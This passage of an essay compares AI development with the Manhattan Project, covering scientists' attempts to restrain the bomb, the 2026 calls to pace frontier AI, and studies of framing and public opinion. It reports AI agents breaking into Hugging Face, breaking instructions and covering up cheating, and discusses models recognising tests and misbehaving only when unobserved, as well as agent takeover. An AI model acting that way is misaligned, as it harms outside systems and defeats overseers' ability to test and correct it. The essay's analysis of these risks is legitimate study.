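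"AI as Normal Technology" (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a different picture of the danger. By "normal" they mean like electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. They accept that AI may improve quickly in the laboratory, but they think it will spread slowly wherever mistakes could do serious harm, because hospitals, banks and power companies have to test it, reorganise their work around it and satisfy regulators. They therefore expect people to have time to notice and correct problems.

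Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that a very clever system can do little damage unless it is given access to things that matter, and they doubt that companies would grant that access before the system had proved reliable in less important jobs. A system that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail in those jobs first. They regard AI that deceives its testers as an important engineering problem that developers can work on as they do on other faults.

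Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject the policies that the nuclear comparison encourages. A government that thinks of AI as plutonium will try to restrict it to a few trusted organisations. They expect that to fail, because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of matching any given model keeps falling. They also think it would leave society dependent on a few companies and badly prepared for a leak of a dangerous model. They would rather strengthen the likely targets. For example, a model writing an email often lacks the context to distinguish advertising from fraud, so they would put the defence in the recipient's email system.

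Much of this makes sense even to somebody more worried than they are, since better defences are useful whatever the risk. The weakest part is the assumption that a long trial in small jobs will expose a dangerous system. If models can recognise tests, a system might pass each trial and misbehave only when it had something to gain. AI companies also give their newest models a great deal of work inside the company before any hospital or bank has a chance to be cautious.

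In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor narrowed the disagreement in a joint essay in the magazine *Asterisk* with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who had written the scenario in which AI kills nearly everyone. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that nobody had solved alignment and that AI should not control critical systems. They still disagreed, mostly about how soon such a system would come, if it came at all.

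### Hiroshima and the warning shot

Since nobody can calculate the danger, most people will judge it by what they see happen. Hiroshima gave the world a clear demonstration of what the bomb could do. Several researchers whom Hatz reviewed consider this a major difference, because governments have no shared view of AI's risks like the one they formed about the bomb after August 1945. People still argued about what they had seen at Hiroshima. In November 1945, General Groves told a Senate committee that, according to doctors, radiation was "a very pleasant way to die".

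AI today is easier to compare with the years before Hiroshima, when the evidence was much harder to interpret. In 1939 Niels Bohr, who understood fission as well as anyone alive, doubted that a bomb was practical, because separating the uranium would mean turning a whole country into a factory. The Manhattan Project did need industry on nearly that scale, but it built the bomb. Experts who doubt that AI will be catastrophic may be making the same mistake, but scientists have also been right to dismiss many other fears.

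In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", meaning one mild enough to survive and serious enough to learn from. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a sceptical essay of November 2026, disputes part of that. (The title uses the industry's slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone.) Its authors have spent their careers arguing against environmental predictions of doom and do not claim to be experts on AI. They see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. But they accept that the agents broke their instructions, hacked into outside systems and covered up cheating, and they think this is reason enough for concern.

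Whether an agent acts of its own will matters less than it seems to. If it breaks into a company's computers because its training rewarded high scores, people still have to stop the next break-in. The two sides mainly disagree about whether ordinary precautions are enough. The Breakthrough essay expects new risks to resemble old ones and remedies to be close at hand. On that view, the right response to what happened in July is to fix the security around the tests. People who fear a loss of control expect better agents to find ways around better security. Unlike the chance of extinction, this is something researchers can test with each new model, as long as companies report break-ins they would rather keep quiet about.

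## Whether the scientists could control what they had made

A warning shot helps only if someone who hears it can change what happens next. Some physicists tried to restrain the bomb years before it existed, and others were still trying in the 1950s. Most of these attempts failed, though not all for the same reason. This history casts doubt on two assumptions made by people who hold up Oppenheimer as a warning to AI researchers: that scientists can change what happens, and that the atomic physicists tried too late.

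### Szilard and the secrecy of 1939 and 1940

Leo Szilard began trying to control atomic weapons before anyone had discovered fission. He had read *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells's novel about a war with atomic weapons, so he understood what a chain reaction might lead to when he thought of one in 1933. He applied for a patent the next year and later assigned it to the British Admiralty, which could keep it secret. According to Ord, the patent had almost no effect. It played no part in Britain's later decision to pursue a bomb, and because it was secret, it didn't help anyone else.

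He tried again in early 1939, when the news of fission had made the chain reaction easy to think of. He wanted physicists to stop publishing on it so that Germany would not learn how to make a bomb. Enrico Fermi, who had recently left fascist Italy for New York, resisted. Both men believed they were being conservative. Fermi wanted to play down an unlikely result, whereas Szilard wanted to assume the worst and take precautions. (Ord says that AI researchers and safety experts have misunderstood each other in the same way, for instance at a conference in Puerto Rico in 2015.)

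In March 1939 Szilard, Fermi and Edward Teller met to decide whether to publish. Szilard and Teller opposed publication, and Fermi gave way to the majority. But Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris, which Szilard had also asked to keep quiet, published its measurements that spring. This ended the campaign for secrecy, which needed every laboratory to agree.

Szilard did better in 1940, when he had fewer people to persuade. He got Fermi to hold back a finding that graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor. German physicists had measured graphite badly and ruled it out, which left them dependent on heavy water from a single source that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Szilard also persuaded the physicist Louis Turner to delay a letter describing how to make what is now called plutonium.

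It's hard to say how much the secrecy hindered Germany. Soviet physicists published accurate figures for graphite in a prominent journal and the Germans apparently missed them, so they might have missed Fermi's too. According to Ord, German physicists had also worked out by July 1940, without Turner's help, that plutonium could fuel a bomb. The secrecy was also a clue, because Soviet physicists noticed that famous names had disappeared from the American journals.

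Katja Grace investigated for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) whether Szilard really had foreseen a dangerous technology and made it safer. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her answer, a qualified yes. Szilard made several important predictions that came true, and his secrecy probably slowed the German project on average across the ways things might have gone. It may have made little actual difference, because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons.

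Grace is also sceptical about the effect of the famous letter that Szilard and Einstein sent to Roosevelt. *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* (Posner, 2026) repeats the usual account that the letter set off the Manhattan Project. Grace concluded that it led to Lyman Briggs's committee, but that the committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration. If she is right, people overestimate how much Szilard did both to start the bomb and to stop it.

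### Bohr, Rotblat and the objections of 1945

Once the government took over, scientists could no longer restrain the bomb by keeping quiet. In 1941 Roosevelt reserved decisions about its use for a small committee, and Vannevar Bush told the physicists to help build it and not to discuss policy. Ord thinks this was a large mistake, because the scientists did much of the best thinking about atomic weapons and the politicians spent little time on the subject.

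In 1944 Niels Bohr proposed that the United States and Britain tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it and start talks on international control, in the hope of avoiding an arms race. He met Churchill in May and Roosevelt in August. Churchill rejected the proposal and thought Bohr "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens.

Accounts differ on whether Bohr persuaded Roosevelt. Ord writes that he did, and that Churchill then blocked the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, write that Bohr only thought he had made an impression, and that Roosevelt came away thinking Bohr might be a security risk. Their version fits the later events better, since in September Roosevelt and Churchill signed a note that rejected Bohr's idea and called for inquiries into his activities. Roosevelt was also known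 for not disagreeing with people to their faces.

Ord points out that Bohr's plan would have given away little, since Soviet spies were already inside the project. That is clear only in hindsight, and nobody knows whether Stalin would have responded well. Bohr also had not worked out how anyone would inspect factories or dispose of bombs.

Joseph Rotblat had a more modest aim when he left Los Alamos. He wanted to end his own part in the work, and the project continued without him. None of his colleagues followed him, partly because he could not tell them his reasons. He later recalled that some had also stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some because they wanted to wait until Japan was beaten, and some because they feared for their careers.

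Rotblat's departure mattered more later, as he spent decades bringing Western and Soviet scientists together to discuss disarmament and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Scientific American's *The Manhattan Project Shows Scientists’ Moral and Ethical Responsibilities* compares him with Oppenheimer, who also knew the danger but chose differently, and adds that few people have heard of Rotblat. In another essay for Scientific American, an AI researcher finds it troubling that no other scientist left, even after Germany surrendered.

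The Franck Report, written by seven Chicago scientists in June 1945, aimed to prevent an arms race. It argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that any later agreement would need, so the government should first show the bomb to other nations in a desert or on a barren island. The committee in charge of the bomb's use asked its panel of four scientific advisers, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, to look for a harmless demonstration that would make Japan surrender. The panel reluctantly concluded that there wasn't one, and added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in political and military problems.

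Officials and their advisers did consider the Franck Report's proposal for a demonstration, but it failed partly because other scientists, who had much better access to the government, disagreed with it. Spicker writes in a blog essay on AI and the bomb that the government ignored the report, which is fair only as a description of how it treated the report's argument about the arms race.

A poll of 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory that July suggests they were divided. Only 15 percent wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way would be most effective. The largest group, 46 percent, chose "a military demonstration in Japan" followed by another chance to surrender. That wording was vague enough that a supporter of bombing Hiroshima could have chosen it.

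In his petition of 17 July, Szilard asked Truman to consider the danger of an arms race and not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed terms of surrender and refused them. Truman never saw the petition. Ord says it got no further than James Byrnes, the incoming secretary of state, who opposed it. The more common account is that Groves held it until 1 August, a week after the army had issued the order to drop the bomb. Ord also says the petition encouraged Groves to act against Szilard and fire many of its signers.

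Hardly anyone at Los Alamos had the chance to sign the petition. Szilard had asked Teller to circulate it there, and Teller consulted Oppenheimer. Teller later said Oppenheimer told him that scientists had no business using their prestige to influence political decisions. Oppenheimer had done so himself a few weeks earlier, as one of the four advisers. Teller is not an entirely reliable witness, since he and Oppenheimer became enemies and he had his own reasons for refusing. He wrote to Szilard that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to convince people that the next war would be fatal. Still, Oppenheimer did keep the petition from circulating at the laboratory he ran. AI researchers now take him as a warning about speaking up too late, but he also helped to stop other scientists from speaking up before the bomb was used.

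### The Baruch Plan

After Hiroshima the scientists could speak in public, and for about a year politicians listened to them. Some thirty of them went to Washington in the autumn of 1945 to brief politicians and give interviews. Their aim at home was to keep atomic energy out of the army's hands, and they succeeded. Portside describes how they marshalled support for the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a civilian agency answerable to the president and Congress. (Oppenheimer had supported the rival bill that the army preferred.)

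The scientists also wanted international control, and they got far before they failed. In January 1946 Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a public electricity authority. It relied on consultants led by Oppenheimer, who taught the others how atomic energy worked and then wrote most of the plan.

Oppenheimer and his colleagues thought that inspectors alone would never catch a country determined to cheat. They proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations should own every uranium mine and every dangerous nuclear plant in the world. It would spread its plants among many countries so that, if the scheme broke down and governments seized whatever was on their soil, no country would have a great advantage.

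Truman then appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" and rewrote the plan. Five days after Baruch's speech in June, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with his own plan.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and plants | The authority owns them all | The authority runs the dangerous plants, and private firms mine and refine | National governments keep them |
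| American bombs | Given up in stages, with details left vague | Given up late, after a survey of Soviet resources | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Cheating | Plants in many countries limit what a cheat can gain | Swift punishment, which no country can veto | Each country punishes offenders under its own laws, and the veto stays |

Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, what the Americans did not know about its research and what they did not know about its uranium. Baruch wanted it to give up both at the start. Gromyko's demand that the United States disarm first was just as unacceptable to Washington. Ten countries voted for the plan in the United Nations commission in December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect killed it.

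Baruch's changes worsened the plan's already poor chances, but Zaidi and Dafoe argue that its failure was "overdetermined", meaning any one of several causes would have been enough. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet military secrets, and Stalin would not accept foreign inspectors. He had also decided to build a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb.

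American support was shallow too. Groves had persuaded Truman that the monopoly would last for many years, and few people could contradict him because he controlled the secret information. A military plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but the country had only about seven at the end of that year. Public opinion was also inconsistent. In September 1945 about 70 percent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, though 90 percent thought other countries would soon have it anyway.

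The scientists also made mistakes. Oppenheimer put too much faith in "denaturing", a proposed way of treating uranium and plutonium so that they would work in a power station but not in a bomb. Other scientists soon criticised it as impractical, and nobody has made it work. The scientists' movement also spent far more effort on the domestic law than on examining the international plan, and it had no effective response when news of Soviet spies broke in February 1946 or when Truman chose Baruch a month later.

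Los Alamos National Laboratory nevertheless considers the plan relevant today because of its legacy in nuclear safeguards, the system of checks on civilian nuclear material. The physicists helped to invent these checks, which became useful once governments had more modest aims.

### The hydrogen bomb and the loss of Oppenheimer's clearance

In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet test, Oppenheimer and the other scientists advising the Atomic Energy Commission considered whether the United States should rush to build a hydrogen bomb. All eight who attended advised against it. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide". They hoped that American restraint would set an example and that ordinary atomic bombs would be enough to deter an attack.

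On 31 January 1950, Truman overruled the scientists who had advised against building the hydrogen bomb. Teller, Lawrence and several officials had lobbied hard for it, and Truman is said to have asked his advisers only whether the Russians could build one too. Since they could, he thought he had no choice. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union had a comparable weapon by 1955. Taking the scientists' advice probably wouldn't have stopped the race. Andrei Sakharov, who designed the Soviet bomb and later became a dissident, wrote that Stalin would have treated American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness.

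Oppenheimer's advice later contributed to the loss of his security clearance. The commission suspended it in December 1953 on a list of charges, most of them about his communist associations before and during the war and the last about his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. At the hearing in the spring of 1954, the commission's lawyer used secret files that Oppenheimer's own lawyers could not see, and the FBI had been tapping their conversations with him. Teller testified that he would feel safer if public matters were in other hands. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed four to one on 29 June, the day before the clearance would have expired.

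In December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, voided the decision because the commission had broken its own rules. That cleared Oppenheimer's name 55 years after his death, but other government scientists had already learned from the hearing that officials might one day hold their advice against them.

Von Hippel (2024), a physicist who has worked on arms control for decades, notes that many scientists nevertheless tried to influence nuclear policy and that some succeeded. The best-known success is probably the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Scientists had shown that fallout was getting into milk and children's teeth, which gave parents a reason to complain to their governments. Szilard had nothing similar in 1945, when the bomb was secret and had not yet hurt anyone.

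### How much one case can prove

Grace, Ord, and Zaidi and Dafoe all wrote about these events for what they might teach people who work on AI or other powerful technologies. None of them found the scientists powerless. Ord lists individuals who may have changed the date of the bomb by a year or more, and thinks the physicists showed real foresight. But he concludes that their attempts to steer events had "some notable successes" and did not obviously do good overall. They built the bomb because they feared Germany, and spies among them gave the Soviet Union a start on its own bomb.

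Zaidi and Dafoe are more hopeful about what experts can do. They advise technical experts to learn politics and find allies, because a scientist's help in shaping policy may be worth more than slightly better research. Yet they think clearer, better informed policymaking would probably not have produced international control in 1946, so an expert could follow all of their advice and still fail.

The evidence for any of this is thin. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that they have a sample of one, in which a single shock could have changed the outcome, and advise readers to study how people made decisions instead of who won. Ord has a little more evidence, because he can compare how five great powers tried to build a bomb during the war. Only one succeeded in time, so the comparison helps with questions about building a bomb but not with questions about restraint. MIRI noted that nobody had separately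 vetted Grace's conclusions.

The disagreement over Bohr and Roosevelt is a reason for caution here. Ord studied their meeting for the same purpose as Zaidi and Dafoe, but the two accounts lead to opposite conclusions about whether scientists can persuade a president.

Scientists sometimes do hold back discoveries, as Fermi and Turner did at Szilard's urging, and the Acheson-Lilienthal Report shows that a country with a decisive weapon can consider giving it up. These cases don't show how often such things happen, or whether they would happen with AI. Two of the many differences Zaidi and Dafoe list between AI and nuclear weapons make AI harder to control. Private companies lead the research, and AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful, whereas a country that can survive a nuclear attack and strike back gains much less from additional bombs.

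### The attempts to slow AI in 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories from the largest American companies and smaller ones such as Thinking Machines. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that more had joined by the next day. The signatories asked for the government's help in preparing for a slowdown, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

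Altman had moved in the same direction. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it made OpenAI pause its own training. He later said developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to "harden" against what it could do.

Dario Amodei went further on 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation, in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) explains why he had changed his mind. In 2023 Amodei had thought a slowdown made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very well. He now thought that newer models could do both, and that researchers would learn something from studying them. He believed that another year or two before AI reached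 "critical levels" could reduce the risk substantially if companies spent it on alignment. He also feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

Amodei set out three steps, the first of which was the promise to give outside evaluators access. Pacing, he said, meant giving companies enough time to make each model safe and outsiders enough time to confirm it. "Pacing does not mean halting model training," he wrote, as quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Altman promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). Demis Hassabis supported the direction but said that the details needed work.

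Other executives disagreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said each company should set its own pace, since the law already made it liable for harm, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia rejected a pause. President Trump called the alarm a "hoax" and part of a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said a slowdown would only help China, according to the Reuters account in NDTV. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* adds that Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. Chinese state media accused Amodei of seeking a slowdown to preserve an American monopoly.

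Trump's answer probably damages the letter more than the essay, because the signatories had asked for the government's help with a problem the president doesn't think exists. Truman could ignore Szilard because the government owned the bomb, but Amodei, Altman and Musk run their own companies and do not need a president's permission to train a model more slowly.

### What AI researchers can do that the physicists could not

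AI researchers can object in public, and can resign and explain why, as Coxon did. Bohr and Szilard had to rely on private meetings and on documents that officials could ignore, and everything they wrote about the bomb before August 1945 was secret. Most importantly, the heads of several AI companies have publicly agreed with the objectors, whereas Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, did not support Szilard's petition.

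This freedom has limits. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories on the first day and counted 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. Nearly a quarter evidently thought that signing by name might harm them, even with executives on the list. Until May 2024 OpenAI also asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

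The Manhattan Project physicists held no shares in their work. Anthropic's founders and employees together held stock worth $433 billion at the end of the company's first day of public trading, according to Common Dreams. That wealth could make some of them bolder, because they can afford to resign. But those who still hold the stock lose money if the company slows down and its rivals don't.

Competition is the other constraint. After Germany's defeat, the scientists at Los Alamos could have stopped work, and no rival laboratory would have built the bomb for at least a few years. A company that stops today loses its customers to a competitor within weeks. The companies could avoid this by slowing down together, but The Business Times notes that antitrust enforcers might not let them, and that nobody knew how investors would react. Investors didn't seem to mind at first. The same week Altman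 agreed to pace frontier AI development, OpenAI was considering a funding round that would double its valuation to $1.5 trillion. Investors either thought a careful OpenAI would be just as profitable or didn't expect it to slow down much.

### Truman's answer and Ross's

In October 1945, Oppenheimer told Truman that he had blood on his hands, and Truman took the remark as an insult to his own authority. He later called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist" and kept him away from policy. In Truman's view, a scientist who claims a share of the responsibility for using a weapon is being self-important. Scientists have often accepted this view. Spicker writes that physics students learn from the bomb that the decision was going to be made anyway and that it was better to have principled scientists involved. He used to believe this lesson and is now less sure.

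Eric Ross draws the opposite lesson in Common Dreams, that scientists have "considerable influence and agency" and therefore a profound responsibility for what they make. He compares the heads of AI companies with Herman Kahn, a strategist who calmly estimated in 1960 that a nuclear war might kill 160 million Americans and that most of the survivors could lead happy lives.

The record supports Ross about making the bomb and Truman about using it. The physicists had the most power over things they could withhold, such as a paper on graphite or their own work. Once they had handed over a finished weapon, they could only give advice, which officials took when it suited them. Oppenheimer, for all his fame, could not get his plan to the United Nations as he had written it.

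But Truman overstated how much he had decided. Groves later described the president's part as one of non-interference, a choice not to upset the existing plans. Those plans had gained momentum from three years of work by scientists and engineers, and from the $2 billion for which Byrnes thought Congress would want to see results. People who build something at that cost make it harder for anyone else to leave it unused, so they share responsibility with the person who gives the final order.

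Scientists' responsibility to act also does not depend on whether they succeed. Szilard's petition changed nothing, but he was still right to send it if he thought the bombing was wrong. Its failure supports the advice to act before the technology works.

Ross doesn't discuss the danger that scientists who gain influence will use it for their own benefit. Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, draws on a history of the scientists who advised the American government on nuclear strategy during the Cold War and became good at protecting their own position. He argues that experts who disagree about the science of AI are also competing for funding and power. Their warnings may still be true, but these incentives are a reason to prefer proposals that give outsiders more power, such as access for independent evaluators, to proposals that leave the same experts in charge.

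Employees at an AI company have already shown that they can overrule its leaders. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. The board gave in within days. This is strong evidence for Ross's view that researchers have power when they act together. But the employees used that power to bring back their chief executive, when many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that his dismissal had put at risk.

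## Whether the comparison changes public opinion or policy

Most people who compare AI development with the Manhattan Project can't put pressure on OpenAI by threatening to quit. They hope the comparison will persuade the public or a government. Its critics presumably think it can persuade people too, since they bother to object to it.

Examples of people using the comparison are easy to find, and proposals that copy nuclear institutions are not much harder to find, but neither shows that the comparison made anyone think or act differently. Someone who already feared AI, or already wanted to beat China, had a reason to mention the bomb.

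### What the polls of 2026 can show

Americans are worried about AI. In a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64 percent of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent thought too slowly. Our World in Data compared five surveys in November and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in all five.

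These figures don't show why people held their views. By late September Americans could have heard about the break-in at Hugging Face, Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, and some had also read that AI scientists were having an Oppenheimer moment. All of this news came within about two months, so any of it could have raised their concern. Some of the concern also has nothing to do with extinction, and people can object to a data centre next door whether or not they have heard AI compared with the Manhattan Project. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* mentions another AP-NORC poll, in which 53 percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41 percent a year earlier.

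Concern about AI doesn't determine which policies people want, either. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to want regulation, whatever their politics. This correlation doesn't prove that fear made them want it. Alex Karp, by contrast, accepts that there is reason to fear advanced AI but wants the Pentagon to buy much more of it. A comparison that frightened people might therefore win support for his position as well as Senator Markey's.

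### Experiments on wording and warnings

To find out how the comparison affects public opinion, researchers would have to show it to some people and not to others. No published study appears to have done this with the Manhattan Project, but several have tested something similar.

When people choose their own metaphors for AI, they seem to pick much friendlier ones than the atomic bomb. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, 2025) collected more than 12,000 responses from Americans over a year and sorted their metaphors into 20 common types. On the whole, the metaphors treated AI as warm and competent, and the warmth increased by 41 percent during the year. A speaker who compares AI to a bomb is therefore working against what many listeners already believe.

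The closest thing to a test of arms-race language is a 2018 survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe. They told all 2,000 American respondents that, according to analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some respondents then read a short article that either urged America to stay ahead or warned that the race could end in a catastrophic war. Most of the articles hardly changed respondents' preferences, but a warning that quoted Elon Musk reduced support for spending more on military AI. The experiment could not measure the effect of the phrase "arms race" because every respondent had read it.

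In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a system "thinks", affects how people perceive it. They gave 718 Americans articles about AI either with or without such language and found that it had little or no effect. Another 97 people read three unedited articles about AI disasters, one of which warned that AI might soon "rival the immense power of nuclear weapons".

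Those 97 readers came away with a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors to measure the strength of this evidence. The answers fit a real change about 147,000 times better than no change on the question about society, and 37 times better on safety testing. These figures don't measure how large the change was.

The result for safety testing is less reliable than it looks. Participants answered different questions about testing before and after they read the articles, and Hou and colleagues did not compare these 97 people with the other readers. If the second set of questions invited more pessimistic answers, confidence would have fallen even if the articles had no effect. The question about society does not have this problem, because everyone answered the same one twice. The experiment could not establish whether the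 articles made people more afraid of losing control of AI, although that is the effect one would most expect.

None of this can be attributed to the nuclear comparison, because it took up only a sentence or two in several pages of alarming material. The larger experiment also gives some reason to doubt that a phrase has much effect by itself. Hou and colleagues suggest that readers may respond more to an article's substance than to its language.

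People can also change their minds after listening to a speaker. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a talk and discussion at Harvard raised the audience's median estimate of the risk from unrestrained AI development from 50 percent to 70 percent. Estimates rose most among those who knew least about the subject. However, people who choose to attend a talk about extinction are not typical of the public, and this audience's median estimate was already 50 percent before the event.

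The largest experiments tested the complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which a total of 10,800 participants saw news headlines about catastrophe, present harms or AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which still worried them more. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Emma Hoes herself called the catastrophic warnings "sci-fi doom", so she is very unlikely to have been hoping to defend them.

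This counts against Philip Ball's claim that apocalyptic fantasies about AI are a distraction from its real problems. It does not completely refute the claim. Readers can worry about both, but front-page space and parliamentary time are limited, and nobody has run an experiment to test whether the fantasies crowd out the real problems there.

Campaigners want to know what will get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs and children did best, while those about existential risk came last of the six themes. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

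Most of the researchers work for groups that want to mobilise the public, so they have strong reason to look for a message that works, but also some reason to prefer a clear answer. Their method ranks messages against each other, so one had to come last even if all 18 were persuasive. Picking a message on a screen is also very different from writing to a senator. A warning that somebody might use AI to make a weapon is not the same as a claim that AI resembles one.

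A proper test would be simple. Researchers could give everyone the same passage about AI, then tell one group that AI resembles the Manhattan Project, another that it resembles the electrical grid, and a third nothing. They would have to ask about both a pause and a crash programme, since the comparison might increase support for either, and ask again a month later. Hou and colleagues paid their 900 original participants about $15,000 in total, so cost can't be the main obstacle.

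### What *Oppenheimer* did to its audience

Campaigners against nuclear weapons had high hopes for Christopher Nolan's film. Researchers tested whether it met those hopes in Italy, where people argue over the presence of American nuclear weapons.

The researchers surveyed 1,003 Italians in April 2023, before the film came out, and another 1,095 in September. In the second group, 214 people had seen it, 674 planned to and 207 did not. Men, younger people and graduates were more likely to have seen it, so differences in opinion between viewers and non-viewers could have reflected who chose to watch the film rather than its effect. The researchers therefore compared viewers with similar people who had not seen it. As a check, they also used the April survey to estimate what likely viewers had thought before the film came out.

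Seeing *Oppenheimer* made no detectable difference to whether Italians wanted the American weapons removed, wanted more countries or bases to have such weapons, or would approve of their use. Viewers were somewhat more favourable to arms control negotiations, but only with some methods. Translation mistakes in the April survey left fewer questions that could be compared over time, and the two surveys had different respondents.

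If a three-hour film about the bomb did so little to change people's opinions of the bomb, it probably didn't transform their opinions of AI, which it never mentions. It may have affected their opinions of AI a little more, because most people have had less time to form them. People can enjoy a film, remember it and use its phrases without changing their politics.

### The precedent of *The Day After*

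People who expect a film to change policy often cite *The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Roughly 80 to 100 million Americans watched it on 20 November 1983. Anti-nuclear groups organised viewing parties, conservatives accused the network of spreading propaganda, and psychologists prepared for widespread distress.

They also prepared questionnaires, so there is far more evidence about this film than about *Oppenheimer*. Fiske (1986) reviewed the results in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*. The film made people think about nuclear war much more often, but this faded after several weeks. It also made them more pessimistic about surviving one. Study after study found no effect on what they wanted the government to do about arms control or defence spending.

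One reason is that about 77 percent of Americans already supported a freeze on nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union joined in, which left few people to persuade. The same may now be true of AI, since a warning can't do much to persuade the 64 percent who already think it is developing too fast.

Fiske also explains that thinking more about an issue tends to make people hold their existing views more strongly. *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012) describes two families whom a news programme interviewed about *The Day After*. The Bartons, who supported the nuclear freeze, thought the film was a slap in the face for complacent people. The Levys, who supported a strong deterrent, thought it was psychological warfare to make Americans disarm. Both families saw the same message in the film but disagreed about whether it was a good one. People who hear about a Manhattan Project for AI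 may well divide in the same way.

*Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) surveyed random samples of Americans by telephone before and after the broadcast of *The Day After*. It found no new movement against nuclear weapons, but it did find that people had rallied behind President Reagan, whose policies the film's supporters opposed.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) found more evidence of an effect in *Fallout From The Day After*. They surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards, and found that people felt less able to prevent a war but more inclined to join in protests. Many of the changes also appeared in people who had not watched it. This suggests that the publicity mattered as much as the film, and it makes such effects hard to measure because non-viewers are not an unaffected comparison group. The Italian study has the same weakness,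 since comparing viewers with non-viewers would miss any effect that the excitement over *Oppenheimer* had on everybody.

The loss of confidence is a bad sign for anyone who uses the bomb to get people to act on AI. Fiske found that activists differed from other people less in their opinions than in how often they thought about nuclear war and in their belief that they could help prevent it. If a speaker compares AI to the bomb and then says, as Altman did in 2023, that technology happens because it is possible, the speaker encourages people to think about the danger but discourages them from doing anything about it.

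Trippenbach and colleagues treat *The Day After* as a success and explain why extinction by AI is a harder subject. They argue that everyone in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered bombed cities from the Second World War, whereas nobody has experienced an AI takeover. This sensibly explains why the film held people's attention, but the surveys mostly did not find that it changed their politics.

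### One viewer at Camp David

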